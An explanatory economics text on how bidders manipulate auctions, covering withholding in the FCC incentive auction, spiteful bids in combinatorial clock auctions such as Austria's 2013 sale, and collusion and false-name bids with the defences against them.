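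Owners have to withhold only a few stations to produce these increases. About 500 stations shared an owner with another station in the same city, and withholding an average of 29 of them at 84 MHz, or 39 at 126 MHz, was enough. In one simulated equilibrium for Philadelphia, NRJ withholds a small station and gives up a profit of $40.6 million on it. This raises the price of its other station there by $51.8 million and the FCC's total bill in the city by $539 million, with most of the increase going to other owners. Nationwide, owners with a single station in their city gained almost as much in percentage terms as those with several.

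The simulation is a poor guide to the actual dollar amounts. It predicts payouts of $2.8 billion at the final target, but the FCC paid $10.1 billion. Some of its estimates of station values were also far off. It valued KCBS, a Los Angeles station, at $3.3 billion, but the station's owner stayed in the real auction until the offer fell to $205 million.

The prediction is low partly because the simulation assumes every eligible station takes part, when only 898 of the 1,670 UHF stations in the study did. Using the real list of participants raises strategic payouts to $4.76 billion. Withholding then adds $423 million instead of $334 million, though this is a smaller percentage increase (9.8%). This version leaves the absent stations out of the honest auction too, so if a chain kept a station out to push up prices, the simulation would not count the effect. Chains did enter a smaller share of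 their stations (40%) than independent owners did (54%), though they may have had other reasons.

The simulation also lets companies coordinate their stations within a city but not between cities, although stations in neighbouring cities can interfere with each other. When Doraszelski and colleagues let NRJ use its station in Harrisburg to influence prices in Philadelphia, payouts in Philadelphia rose by another 6.3% at the final target. On the other hand, the simulated companies know what every other station is worth. Real owners had to guess, and some may have been too cautious to withhold anything. The simulation is good evidence that withholding could have raised payouts noticeably, but it can't show how much of the real $10.1 billion was due to it.

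Withholding probably did not change how much spectrum the FCC cleared. At the 108 MHz stage, stations asked for $40.3 billion and carriers offered $19.7 billion. Even if withholding had inflated the stations' price by 42.4%, honest bidding would have lowered it only to about $28 billion, still above the carriers' offer. The summary in Microeconomic Insights says withholding may have reduced the amount cleared, but the full study calls a sizable reduction doubtful. Withholding also made little difference to the total value of the stations that closed, and mainly transferred money from taxpayers to station owners.

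### Rules that would have made withholding harder

Doraszelski and colleagues propose a rule under which a company that withholds a station would also have to withhold all its stations with a higher broadcast volume. The rule targets the most profitable form of withholding, in which a company keeps out a low-volume station to raise the price of a high-volume one. In their simulations, it cuts the increase in payouts from 42.4% to 4.6% at 126 MHz and from 13.5% to 3.9% at 84 MHz.

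The restriction would not stop every case of strategic withholding. In the earlier example, A and B have equal volumes, so the firm could still withhold B. If A had a higher volume, the firm would have to withhold A too in order to withhold B, which would leave it nothing to sell. The restriction could also hurt an honest company that wanted to keep a small station and sell a large one. The economists did not examine whether the restriction would survive a legal challenge.

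Allowing slightly more interference would also have helped. Congress had told the FCC to preserve the stations' audiences, and the FCC decided that no station should lose more than 0.5% of the population it served. A limit of 2% or 10% would have made it easier to replace one station with another, so withholding one would have had less effect on prices. In simulations for Philadelphia, looser limits reduced both total payouts and the scope for withholding. However, more viewers would have lost a signal.

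Aperjis and colleagues suggest a version of the VCG auction that treats a company as one bidder. In the example with A, B and C, this would remove the firm's reason to withhold B. Without the firm's two stations, the FCC would have to buy C for $90 million, so an honest firm would receive $90 million for A, the same amount the FCC pays when the firm withholds B. Honest reports would help the FCC choose the right stations to close, but they would not necessarily reduce what it pays. The auction would also run into the computing problems that led the FCC to reject VCG.

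### The designers' defence

Milgrom and Segal say their main concern was to attract hundreds of small broadcasters, who would have to sell if the auction was to close the least valuable stations. Few of these owners were likely to hire expensive advisers, and most planned to sell no more than one station in any city. They would be more likely to enter if they could easily see their best strategy. The higher participation of independent owners fits this account, although nobody knows how many would have entered a different auction.

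They also say that market power became a bigger concern after the design was mostly complete, when investors bought several stations in the same city. That explains why the design did not anticipate the investors, but not why it overlooked existing chains. The FCC welcomed outside investors because it expected them to be more willing to sell than "sentimental" owners, such as religious groups and colleges. The designers had considered using bids from other areas to cap offers where there was little competition, but this was judged too complex. Other known mechanisms for bidders with several items gave weaker guarantees as the number of items grew.

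Simulations also support the FCC's design. In Milgrom and Segal's tests on 202 stations in and around New York, it cost 24% less than VCG on average. The total value of the stations it closed was only 5% above the lowest possible. It needed 1.5 hours of computing time, compared with more than 90 days for VCG. But these tests assumed that every station had a separate owner who bid honestly, so they cannot be used to rebut the criticism about chains.

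The strongest argument for the auction is its overall result. Ausubel and his co-authors, who also worked on the auction, point out that carriers valued the spectrum at $19.3 billion or more, while giving it up cost the broadcasters at most $10 billion. Withholding doesn't undermine this comparison, because if some stations sold for more than they were worth, the cost to broadcasters was even lower. The comparison does leave out any loss to viewers. Two years later, the same three economists wrote that withholding had posed "a serious challenge to the reverse auction". Doraszelski and colleagues, the auction's most thorough critics, still call it "a triumph of modern market design".

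## What happens when bidders want rivals to pay more?

The station owners in the FCC's auction held some stations back to sell others for more. Mobile operators that buy spectrum may want to raise the price a competitor pays, even when this earns them nothing in the auction itself. The combinatorial clock auction (CCA), which governments in Europe, Canada and Australia adopted to sell spectrum, let operators do this at little risk.

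### How the auction works

A CCA sells blocks of frequencies in one or more bands, and firms bid for packages of blocks.

1. In the clock stage, the auctioneer announces a price per block for each band, and each firm states how many blocks it wants. If demand in a band exceeds supply, the price rises in the next round. The stage ends when no band has excess demand, but nobody has won anything yet.
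2. In the supplementary stage, firms submit sealed bids for other packages and may raise their earlier bids.
3. The auctioneer takes all the bids from both stages and finds the combination with the highest total, accepting at most one bid from each firm. Each winner pays roughly its VCG price, the loss that its presence causes the other bidders.

Package bidding protects a firm from paying for only part of a combination that is useless unless complete. Supporters of the combinatorial clock auction (CCA) also expected its payment rule to make honest bidding the best strategy, and its clock stage to show firms which packages were within their reach. *Strategic Complexities in the Combinatorial Clock Auction* (Gretschko, Knapek and Wambach, 2012) cites one regulator's 2011 promise that the format "allows bidders to use a simple strategy". Ausubel and Baranov (2014) wrote that governments had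 recently used the CCA for more major spectrum auctions than any other format.

The CCA was never fully strategy-proof. Rivals can watch the clock stage before they write their sealed bids, so a firm's early bids may change the bids it faces later, which cannot happen in a sealed VCG auction. Gretschko and colleagues, who have advised bidders, describe a firm that stays in the clock stage beyond its true value. Its rival concludes that it cannot win, prepares no sealed bids, and loses blocks that it would have won if the first firm had bid truthfully. Most CCAs also raise some winners' payments above the VCG level, so that no other group of bidders has offered more in total than the winners pay. With this adjustment, a winner's own bid can affect its price.

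### A losing bid that costs a rival money

Even the pure VCG rule doesn't make honest bidding best if firms care what their rivals pay. Suppose two blocks are for sale, and each of two firms values one block at 10 and two blocks at 12. If both bid honestly, each wins one block and pays 12 − 10 = 2. If the first firm instead raises its bid for two blocks from 12 to 19, the two bids of 10 for single blocks still have the highest total. The first firm still wins one block for 2, but its rival now pays 19 − 10 = 9.

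| | First firm's gain | Rival's gain | Seller's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both bid honestly | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| First firm bids 19 for two blocks | 8 | 1 | 11 |
| Both firms bid 19 for two blocks | 1 | 1 | 18 |
| First firm bids 21 for two blocks | 0 | 0 | 12 |

Bidders who want rivals to pay more violate the premise that each bidder cares only about its own outcome and payment. Economists call bids like the 19 "spiteful", although the motive may be commercial. A competitor that has overpaid may have a worse credit rating and less money to spend on its network. Gretschko and colleagues add that managers worry about their careers if their company seems to have paid more than others for similar frequencies.

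As the last row of the table shows, a firm that bids too much for the larger package wins it and pays more for the second block than it is worth. In a sealed auction, the firm would have to guess how high it could bid without winning the package. If its rival valued one block at only 5 and two at 7, the bid of 19 would win both blocks for 7, and the firm would gain 5 instead of 8.

### How the clock stage makes such bids safe

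The clock stage removes much of this guesswork. To encourage honest bids in the clock stage, most CCAs limit the sealed bids according to what each firm did earlier. One common limit is the final cap. If a firm was asking for $\tilde x$ blocks when the clock stopped at price $\tilde p$, its bid $S(x)$ for any other number of blocks $x$ must satisfy

$$S(x) \;\le\; S(\tilde x) + \tilde p\,(x-\tilde x).$$

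Suppose the clock stops when demand exactly equals supply. To give one firm more blocks, the auctioneer would have to take the same number from others. The cap lets the first firm offer at most $\tilde p$ for each extra block, and the others' bids fall by at least $\tilde p$ for each block they lose. So no other allocation can have a higher total bid, whatever sealed bids the firms submit. Every firm knows it will get the package it last asked for, so it can bid up to the cap on larger packages without risk of winning them.

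A firm has to prepare to use this opportunity. In the example, an honest firm stops asking for a second block when the price reaches 2, and the cap then limits its bid for two blocks to 12. To bid 19, it must keep asking for two blocks until the price reaches 9. Its rival wants only one by then, so the firms are asking for three blocks in total and the price keeps rising. When the first firm drops to one block, the clock stops and the firm can safely bid 10 + 9 = 19 for two.

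A firm that expects spiteful bids from its rivals may do best to bid dishonestly itself. Gretschko and colleagues point out that it can understate its demand so that the clock stops early, at a price that leaves its rivals little room to bid spitefully. But it then gives up the chance to win a larger package it may want.

### The Austrian auction of 2013

In September and October 2013, Austria used a CCA to sell 28 blocks in three bands. The bidders were the country's three mobile operators, and none could buy more than half of the spectrum. The Austrian regulator, RTR, described what happened in *Result of the 2013 multiband auction driven by consistently offensive bidding strategy* (2013).

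The clock stage lasted 72 rounds. The regulator at first hid total demand from the bidders because a recent merger had left only three operators and it feared collusion. In round 39, with demand still about 15% above supply, it began to reveal more information so that the bidders could settle their demands quickly, but they kept bidding aggressively. When the clock stopped, the blocks cost just over 2 billion euros at the final clock prices, but under the second-price rule the firms would have paid only about 770 million.

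The three firms then submitted more than 4,000 sealed bids. Over 65% of these were for the largest packages the rules allowed, at close to the highest permitted prices. On smaller packages, the firms sometimes bid only 60% to 70% of the permitted maximum. The auction raised about 2 billion euros. The regulator calculated that it would have raised about 1 billion without the bids for very large packages.

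| Operator | Blocks won | Price |
|---|---|---|
| A1 Telekom | 14 | €1,030 million |
| T-Mobile | 9 | €654 million |
| Hutchison | 5 | €330 million |

The extra billion does not measure spite. A1 Telekom won exactly half the blocks, so at least one of the bids for the largest packages was serious. The regulator's calculation removes these bids both when choosing the winners and when setting the prices, so it describes an auction in which A1 could not have won what it did.

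### Spite, insurance or real demand?

Two of the three operators challenged the result in court. RTR's *Multiband Auction 2013* (2014) summarises their objections and the regulator's replies. The operators argued that two firms could have bought all the spectrum and left the third with none, so bidders had to protect themselves by bidding excessively or trying to knock out a rival first. One operator had reportedly come close to winning no spectrum. They also objected to the generous limits on how much each firm could buy and to the secrecy about demand. The Administrative Court upheld the regulator's decisions in December 2014.

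The regulator replied that a bid for a large package is poor insurance. Suppose firm $i$ hopes to win a small package, and firm $j$ could win either a small package alongside it or a large one that pushes $i$ out. Firm $i$ loses its place only if

$$b_j(\text{large}) - b_j(\text{small}) \;>\; b_i(\text{small}).$$

Firm $i$'s bid for a large package does not appear in this condition. The firm protects itself with a high bid for the small package, and the rules let each firm raise its bid for its last clock package without limit. The regulator said that by round 58 all three firms had reduced their demands enough for each to secure a place this way.

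This is a strong reply to the insurance argument. Under the VCG formula, a higher bid on the package a firm wins cannot raise anyone else's price, so sensible insurance bids could not have doubled the revenue. But the operators may have misunderstood the rules or doubted their own calculations. The regulator called the belief that large bids offer protection an easy mistake to make.

The large bids may also have reflected real demand. Seven blocks in one band let an operator run old and new technologies side by side. An operator might also pay a great deal for half the spectrum to leave a competitor short. The regulator thought this motive was weak, because even an operator that won nothing would still have held at least 17% of the country's paired mobile spectrum in 2019. But it accepted that some bidders may have wanted to raise their competitors' costs.

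Janssen and Kasberger (2019), in *On the clock of the combinatorial clock auction*, take the final payments as a sign of aggressive bidding because they were almost the same as the final clock prices. If each extra block is worth less to a firm than the one before, a second-price rule should normally produce lower payments. The regulator had also blamed aggressive bidding for the high revenue in 2013. In its 2014 reply, it added the merger as a reason, since operators with fewer competitors can expect higher profits from the same spectrum. It also argued that the spectrum must have been worth more than the winners paid, because they had bid more than they paid. That doesn't follow if the winners had bid above their true values for safety.

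Outsiders cannot establish why the firms bid as they did because the Austrian regulator did not publish the bids. Falk, Marsden and Pike (2014), in *Review of country benchmarks used for setting lump sum values*, found that Austrian prices for two of the three bands were unusually high by European standards, but said that nobody could verify the allegations of strategic bidding. They wrote the review for Telefónica UK, which wanted the British regulator, Ofcom, to give Austrian prices less weight when it set licence fees. The Austrian prices are good evidence that large bids raised the payments, but weak evidence of why the firms made those bids.

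### What a little spite does to the auction

Economists have also modelled how spiteful firms would bid. Maarten Janssen and Vladimir Karamychev showed that firms could use the sealed bids to raise one another's costs without risking winning a package they didn't want. Janssen and Kasberger then analysed both stages together, using a model in which two firms compete for shares of a divisible good. The firms' spite is very weak, in that each maximises its own profit and harms its rival only when doing so doesn't reduce that profit.

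Janssen and Kasberger prove that when bidders want rivals to pay more, no equilibrium can both give the spectrum to the firms that value it most and reveal each firm's strength during the clock stage. If the clock stage revealed that a firm was strong, its rival would know how far it could safely push up the price, so a strong firm prefers to look weaker than it is. The two advertised benefits of the combinatorial clock auction (CCA), an efficient result and a clock stage that helps firms learn, therefore conflict.

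Efficient equilibria can exist when the firms know enough about each other, but the clock stage then reveals little, because both firms ask for everything until a certain price and then suddenly cut their demands. When the firms are very unsure about each other's strength, every equilibrium is inefficient. Some strong firms reduce their demand late in the clock stage to hide their strength, and the caps then stop them from bidding their full values in the sealed stage. A sealed VCG auction with the same firms always has an efficient equilibrium, so the clock stage causes the inefficiency.

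Janssen and Kasberger say that their equilibria resemble the bidding in Austria, but the resemblance is only partial. According to the regulator, all three Austrian operators had begun to cut their demands by round 12, while the firms in the efficient equilibria ask for everything until they suddenly cut back.

### What budgets add

Spite is more dangerous for firms with limited budgets. Even without spite, a budget can leave a firm in a VCG auction with no bid that is always best, as Ausubel and Milgrom's two-licence example showed. *Budget Constraints in Combinatorial Clock Auctions* (Janssen, Karamychev and Kasberger, 2015) gives an example in which three firms compete for four identical blocks. The first firm values one block at 5.9 and two at 12, but it can spend only 9. It cannot safely bid 12 for two blocks, because its rivals' bids might make it pay 9.5. It can bid 9 for two blocks,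 but must then decide how much to bid for one.

| Bids for one and two blocks | Against weaker rivals | Against stronger rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 5.9 and 9 | Wins one, gains 2.9 | Wins one, gains 0.4 |
| 2.9 and 9 | Wins two, gains 4.5 | Wins nothing |

The first pair of bids makes the firm more likely to win at least one block. The second pair keeps the true difference in value between one and two blocks, which gives the firm a better chance of winning two.

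A firm's budget can also affect what other firms pay, even when the firm spends far less than its budget. In another example, three firms with identical values win identical packages and pay 11 each. If one of them has a budget of 45 and won't bid above it, that firm still pays 11, but the other two pay only 7 because the budget lowers that firm's bids for larger packages.

Bidding cautiously can therefore be expensive. According to Gretschko and colleagues, companies often refuse to bid above their budgets, even though winners in a CCA rarely pay their full bids. Janssen and colleagues describe three firms, each with a budget of 23. If none bids above 23, each wins an identical package for nothing. But if one firm works out from the clock stage that it cannot win a larger package, it can safely bid 40 for that package. Its two rivals then pay 17 each, while it still pays nothing.

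Firms may go further and make bids that are safe only if they have correctly predicted what the others will do. In some of the equilibria that Janssen and colleagues found, the most aggressive firm pays 19 and the other two each pay 23, their whole budget. Each firm would therefore rather be the aggressive one, but if two try it, they win larger packages than they planned and owe far more than they can afford.

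How often this happens is unknown because companies rarely disclose their budgets. Janssen and Karamychev, who had advised bidders in European auctions, offer mostly indirect evidence that budgets matter, such as falls in bidders' share prices during long auctions.

### Other countries and other rules

Switzerland's CCA also produced a lopsided result, with one operator, Sunrise, paying much more than the other bidders for comparable spectrum, as Janssen and Kasberger note. Spite is one possible reason, but unequal prices do not prove it, because honest bidders in a VCG auction can pay very different prices for identical items. If the first firm in the two-block example had really valued two blocks at 19, both firms would have been bidding honestly and would still have paid 2 and 9.

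In 2012, Ofcom decided not to use the final cap in Britain's 2013 auction because it would let firms place bids that they knew could not win but that might raise rivals' prices. It kept a looser limit, the relative cap, which restricts a firm's bids for larger packages according to the prices at which the firm reduced its demand. With only the relative cap, the sealed bids can change who wins what, so spiteful bids are riskier.

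Honest firms also lost the certainty that the final cap would have given them. Ausubel and Baranov, as reported by Gretschko and colleagues, calculated how much each firm in the British auction would have had to bid to be sure of keeping its last clock package. Vodafone would have needed to bid 245% of the final clock price, Telefónica 282% and EE 697%. A firm with a strict budget could hardly bid that much, even if it expected to pay far less.

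Telefónica was unhappy that it won no spectrum in the 2.6 GHz band while EE, which already held more, won a large share. Marsden and Sorensen, consultants writing for Telefónica, called this outcome "almost certainly inefficient". Telefónica had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and an inefficient result would not by itself show that anyone had bid out of spite.

Oxera's *5G spectrum* (2021) reports that Britain returned to the older simultaneous multiple-round auction in 2018 and used it again in March 2021. In this format, prices rise over many rounds and the winners pay their own bids. A firm can still push up a rival's price, but only by bidding for the same spectrum, which it may then have to buy. The older format also has weaknesses that the combinatorial clock auction (CCA) was meant to fix. Firms may ask for less than they want to end the auction while prices are low, and without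 package bids they may win only part of a combination they need.

Denmark tried another solution in 2016, a combinatorial multi-round auction that still allows package bids. Denmark used the format twice more, and Norway used it once.

Austria also reconsidered its rules. A consultation document from RTR (2018) recommended simple rules that would be robust against strategic bidding and would let firms bid back if they were about to end up with nothing. Being unable to do so had been one of the operators' main complaints. In 2019, Austria sold its next major band through a simple clock auction. For the 2020 sale, its advisers compared a hybrid of the clock and multiple-round formats with two package auctions, one based on the CCA, according to the consultancy Takon.

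RTR (2022) still included the CCA among the options it put out for consultation. For one scenario, the advice was to use a simple clock auction again, unless firms were likely to need packages covering several regions or there were serious concerns that they would bid strategically to drive up prices.

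## How do bidders collude or pose as several bidders?

Bidders can cooperate to keep one another's prices down, and strategy-proofness doesn't protect a seller against this. It guarantees only that a single participant can't gain by changing a single report, so it doesn't cover two bidders who change their bids together or one bidder who enters under two names.

### Why second-price auctions suit bidding rings

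A bidding ring is a group of bidders who agree not to compete with each other. Suppose an item is worth 40 to Olga and 35 to Paul, and the best bid from anyone else is 10. If everyone bids honestly in a second-price auction, Olga wins and pays 35. If Paul agrees to stay out, she pays 10 and can give him part of the 25 she saves. The ring gains only because it contains the two highest bidders; if an honest outsider were in second place, Paul's absence would not change the price.

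Paul has no reason to break the agreement. Olga still bids 40, so to win he would have to outbid her and pay 40 for something worth 35 to him. In a first-price auction, Olga would pay her own bid, so the ring would save money only if she bid little more than 10. Paul could then bid 12 and make a profit of 23. The feature that makes the second-price auction strategy-proof therefore also keeps the ring stable, because Olga can deter Paul by bidding her full value without having to pay it.

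A ring in a first-price auction has to control its members' bids, and even that may not be enough if members can also bid through a stand-in whom the ring does not control. *Bidder collusion* (Marshall and Marx, 2007) finds that this option reduces what a ring can earn in a first-price auction but makes no difference in a second-price one.

Paul gains nothing unless Olga pays him, so weak group strategy-proofness does not rule out their deal. A VCG auction that sells several items can lack even this limited protection.

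### Two losing bidders who win for nothing

Ausubel and Milgrom give an example with two licences. A large bidder offers $2 billion for the pair and nothing for a single licence. Two small bidders each want one licence and value it at $500 million. If all three bid honestly, the large bidder wins and pays $1 billion, the combined value of the licences to the small bidders.

If the small bidders each bid 2, their combined bid of 4 beats the large bidder's 2, and each wins a licence. Under the VCG rule, each pays the loss that its presence causes the others. If one small bidder were absent, the others could get a value of at most 2, either from the large bidder winning the pair or from the remaining small bidder winning one licence. With both present, the others still get 2, because the other small bidder wins a licence for which it bid 2. Each small bidder therefore pays 2 − 2 = 0.

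| Small bidders' bids | Winner | Prices paid | Small bidders' gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | Large bidder | 1 | 0 and 0 |
| 2 and 0.5 | Small bidders | 1.5 and 0 | −1 and 0.5 |
| 2 and 2 | Small bidders | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

Both small bidders gain without any side payment, so the VCG auction is not group strategy-proof even in the weak sense. The seller loses 1 in revenue, and the licences go to firms that value them at 1 in total, although the large bidder values them at 2.

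The plan requires the small bidders to trust each other. If only one raises its bid, it pays 1.5 for a licence worth 0.5. Its partner gets a free licence whether it raises its own bid or bids honestly, so the partner loses nothing by breaking the deal.

### One bidder under two names

A single firm can carry out the same plan without trusting anyone else. Suppose it values one licence at 0.5 and the pair at 1. Under its own name, it loses to the large bidder. If it registers as two companies and each bids 2 for one licence, it wins both, pays nothing and gains 1.

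A bidder can profit from using false names even when every value it reports is true. Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002), in *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions*, describe a bidder who values each of two goods at 7 and both at 14. A rival offers 12 for the pair. If the bidder uses one name, it wins both goods and pays 12. If it bids 7 for one good under each of two names, each name pays 12 − 7 = 5, for a total of 10. Both bids match the bidder's true values, so an auditor who compared bids with values would not detect the false names.

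These tricks work because the rival wants the goods only as a package. Ausubel and Milgrom prove that bidders can't profit from using false names, and losing bidders can't profit from colluding, if all bidders regard the items as substitutes, meaning that a higher price for one item never makes a bidder want less of another. Suppose the large bidder in their example would also pay 1 for a single licence. The two small bidders could still win by bidding 2 each, but each would pay 1 for a licence worth 0.5 to it.

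If even one bidder might not see the items as substitutes, the others may have values that make it profitable to collude or pose as several bidders. This is a serious limitation, because package bidding is most useful to bidders who need a whole combination of items.

### What stronger guarantees cost

An auction is false-name-proof if a bidder always does best by bidding honestly under a single name. Yokoo and colleagues proved that no auction of several different items can be false-name-proof and always give the items to the bidders who value them most. Their proof compares three situations, in each of which a rival offers 8 for two items together and nothing for either one alone.

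1. One bidder values the first good at 7, and another values the second good at 7. An efficient auction gives each of them one good. Either would still win with a value just above 1, because the total would still exceed 8. The auction therefore cannot charge either of them much more than 1, or that bidder would gain by claiming a value just above 1.
2. A single bidder values each good at 7 and both at 14. It should win both, and the auction cannot charge it much more than 2. Otherwise it could split into two names and pay about 1 under each.
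3. A single bidder values each good at 3 and both at 6. The rival should win. But this bidder can claim to value each good at 7, win both for about 2 and gain about 4.

A false-name-proof auction must therefore sometimes give the goods to the wrong bidder. The simplest one sells everything as a single bundle at the second-highest bid, so an extra bid under another name can only raise the price. In the first situation, this auction would sell both goods to the rival who values them at 8, although the other two bidders value them at 14 in total. *Robust Combinatorial Auction Protocol Against False-Name Bids* (2000) presents another false-name-proof auction, which created more value than the single bundle in simulations but does not guarantee an efficient result.

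Under weak conditions, VCG is the only mechanism that is strategy-proof and efficient and charges losers nothing. With several items, VCG is not even weakly group strategy-proof, so any direct mechanism that is weakly group strategy-proof must sometimes allocate items inefficiently or charge losers. With a single item, though, an ascending auction is both efficient and weakly group strategy-proof.

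The strong form of the property would rule out even Paul's decision to stay out, which helps Olga without hurting him. Yokoo and colleagues mention a rule that satisfies it for a single item, in which the seller sets a fixed price and draws the winner at random from everyone willing to pay more than that. The drawback is that the item may go to someone who values it at 12 instead of someone who values it at 40.

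This lottery is not false-name-proof, because extra names give a bidder extra chances. A false-name-proof auction can also reward collusion. In another example from the same paper, one bidder values two goods at 10 and 9, a second values them at 9 and 10, and each values the pair at 18. Under VCG, false names cannot help either bidder. If both bid honestly, each wins its favourite good and pays 8. If each claims to want only its favourite, both pay nothing. A designer therefore has to check for false names and collusion separately.

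### Coded bids in American spectrum auctions

Some of the best evidence of coordinated bidding comes from auctions that no one had proved strategy-proof. In the 1990s, the FCC sold mobile licences in simultaneous ascending auctions. Bidding stayed open on every licence until a round passed with no new bids, and everyone could see who had bid what.

*Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Cramton and Schwartz, 1999) explains why firms ask for less than they want, using a simple ascending auction of two identical items. Each of two bidders values a second item as much as the first. In equilibrium, both immediately reduce their demand to one item, and the auction ends at a price of zero. When the licences differ, firms also have to work out who gets which one, and some used their bids to communicate about this.

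Cramton and Schwartz studied the auction that ran from August 1996 to January 1997, in which US West and McLeod competed for a licence in Rochester, Minnesota, market number 378. In round 59, US West bid $313,378 for a licence in Waterloo, Iowa, where McLeod had been the highest bidder since round 24. The last three digits of the bid matched Rochester's market number. McLeod had to pay $58,000 more than its earlier bid to recover Waterloo. When US West bid for Rochester again, it also bid $62,378 for a licence that McLeod held in Marshalltown, Iowa. McLeod then gave up on Rochester, and US West won it.

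To see how common this was, Cramton and Schwartz searched all 23,157 bids for apparent retaliation. They looked for firms that had just lost their lead on one licence and then outbid the same rival in a market where they had recently shown no interest. After checking the candidates by hand, they identified 37 bouts of retaliation, 23 of them with coded digits. The retaliating firm quickly won the licence it wanted in 19 of the 37. This evidence is circumstantial, and Cramton and Schwartz make no claims about the bidders' intent.

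Six of the 153 bidders used these signals regularly, and they won about 40% of the spectrum, measured by population covered. On the two blocks of spectrum open to large firms, they paid an estimated $3.06 per person covered, 31% less than the $4.41 other bidders paid, after adjusting for differences between markets. On the block reserved for smaller firms, they paid about 16% less.

The direct effect of the signals looks much smaller. Cramton and Schwartz estimate that successful retaliation lowered the prices of the licences it secured by only $12 million to $18 million in total, in an auction that raised more than $2 billion. But firms had reason to retaliate only where competition was already strong. The threat of retaliation may have mattered more in markets where rivals never challenged these firms. The lower prices the six firms paid are consistent with this, but those firms may also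 have differed from the others in ways the estimates do not capture.

### Small companies with large backers

Bidding credits, which are discounts for small businesses, give large companies a different reason to bid through other firms. Bajari and Yeo (2008), in *Auction Design and Tacit Collusion in FCC Spectrum Auctions*, mention a lawsuit accusing AT&T of using Alaska Native Wireless as a front in an auction that ended in January 2001. Alaska Native Wireless won 16% of the spectrum for $2.9 billion. The alleged harm was that prices were too high rather than too low. According to research that Bajari and Yeo cite, AT&T's presence accounted for about 58% of the final price of licences that the FCC had reserved for small firms.

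A larger dispute followed the FCC auction that ended in January 2015, which was also an ascending auction with no proof of strategy-proofness. Two new companies, Northstar Wireless and SNR Wireless, won licences with bids totalling about $13.3 billion and claimed small-business credits worth $3.3 billion. The satellite television company DISH Network held an 85% stake in each. All three had registered to bid and had disclosed an agreement to coordinate, which the rules then allowed.

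In August 2015, the FCC ruled that DISH effectively controlled both companies, so DISH's revenue counted as theirs and they did not qualify for the credits. It treated their coordinated bidding as one sign of this control. The two companies gave up some of the licences and paid full price for the rest. A federal appeals court upheld the FCC's finding in 2017 but told the agency to give the companies a chance to change their agreements with DISH. The FCC refused the credits again in 2020, and the court upheld that decision in 2022.

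The dispute was over whether legally separate companies were really separate bidders. A list of registered names cannot settle that question, and settling it in this case took seven years of litigation. The companies had not hidden their names or links to DISH, so this was not a false-name bid of the kind Yokoo and colleagues had in mind.

### Agencies that bid for competing advertisers

In online advertising, one agency often bids for several competing advertisers in the same auction. The agency can set these bids together, lowering one client's bid to reduce what another pays, even if neither client asks it to.

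*Marketing Agencies and Collusive Bidding in Online Ad Auctions* (Decarolis, Goldmanis and Penta, 2020) analyses this problem in VCG, which Facebook uses, and in the generalized second-price auction, which the main search engines use. The generalized second-price auction is not strategy-proof, and each advertiser in it pays, per click, the bid of the advertiser one place below. In one example, five advertisers value a click at 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 and compete for four positions, which attract 20, 10, 5 and 2 clicks. If they all bid independently, each auction is expected to raise 96.

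Suppose one agency now bids for the top two advertisers. Under VCG, it can cut the second advertiser's bid from 4 to just above 3. Nobody changes position, but the first advertiser pays about 10 less, so revenue falls to 86. In the generalized second-price auction, the second advertiser would normally bid 3.15, and the agency can cut this to just above the third advertiser's bid of 2.30. The first advertiser then pays about 17 less, and revenue falls to 79.

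An agency can also lower bids that it does not control. If it persistently lowers the bid of a client near the bottom, the independent advertiser just above may bid less too, which reduces the price for the agency's client in the next position up. Decarolis and colleagues conclude that VCG performs better under such collusion than the generalized second-price auction in both revenue and efficiency, although economists usually regard VCG as highly vulnerable to collusion. They also find that competition between agencies limits the losses in some cases but in others leaves the agencies with no stable set of bids.

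This coordination also happens in practice. In *Bid Coordination in Sponsored Search Auctions*, Decarolis, Goldmanis and colleagues (2023) developed a method for detecting it and used it on data from a major search engine. They found coordination in 55% of the cases where advertisers had delegated their bidding to a shared agency, and estimated that it reduced the search engine's revenue by between 5.3% and 10.4%. They inferred the coordination from the bids, so some of these cases may have innocent explanations, but the findings are still much stronger evidence of an economic effect than the theory alone.

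### How well the defences work

The FCC made coded bids impossible by replacing typed amounts with a short menu of permitted bids, but firms could still retaliate without a code. In a 2006 auction that used these menus, Cavalier Wireless outbid T-Mobile for a licence covering Hawaii. T-Mobile responded by bidding on a licence that Cavalier held in Columbia, Missouri, which it bid on only once in the auction. Cavalier took the Columbia licence back and never bid on Hawaii again.

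In 2008 the FCC also hid bidders' identities until the auction was over. Bajari and Yeo counted 136 apparent bouts of retaliation in the 2006 auction and 78 in the 2008 one. By their strictest definition, the number fell from 38 to 17, even though firms placed more than twice as many bids in 2008. This suggests that hiding identities helped, but the two auctions sold different spectrum to different firms. Firms in 2008 also could not see whom they were outbidding, so at least some of the 17 bouts were probably coincidences, and some of the 38 may have been too.

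Hiding bidders' identities disadvantages honest bidders. MetroPCS objected that small firms use their rivals' identities to reassure lenders that a licence is worth its price. Secrecy also does nothing to stop firms that agreed to collude before the auction.

Identity checks are practical in a spectrum auction, which has at most a few hundred bidders, all of whom must disclose their owners. They are much harder online, where a new account costs almost nothing. They also would not stop an advertising agency from coordinating its clients' bids, because the clients really are different companies. An auctioneer would have to ask who chooses each bid as well as who pays for it.

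Where checking identities is impractical, a designer can sometimes remove the advantage of bidding under several. Arnosti, Beck and Milgrom, in *Adverse Selection and Auction Design for Internet Display Advertising*, consider a website that sells advertising space to some advertisers who can judge what each visitor is worth to them and one who cannot. The auction that creates the most value on average uses all the bids to estimate how valuable a visitor is to advertisers in general. A high bidder could distort this estimate by adding a very low bid under a second name. The visitor would then look generally unattractive, and the high bid would look like a sign of an unusually good match.

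Arnosti and colleagues propose giving the ad space to the highest bidder only if its bid exceeds the second-highest by a set factor. Otherwise, the space goes to the advertiser who cannot judge the value of individual visitors. Under this rule, bidders can never gain by submitting an extra bid. If a few excellent matches account for much of the total value, following a power law, the rule captures at least 94.8% of the value that a perfectly informed auctioneer could achieve. This theoretical result covers only one kind of market, but it shows that protecting against false names does not always sacrifice much value.

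A reserve price, the lowest price the seller will accept, limits what a ring can gain. If Olga and Paul's auction had a reserve of 30, their agreement would save them 5 instead of 25. In the VCG example, a reserve of 0.6 per licence would make the small bidders' plan unprofitable, because each would pay more than its licence was worth. But the seller must choose the reserve without knowing the bidders' values, and if it is too high, the item may go unsold. In the 2008 spectrum auction, the minimum opening bids added up to only about a tenth of the final prices, so a ring could still have saved a lot by colluding.

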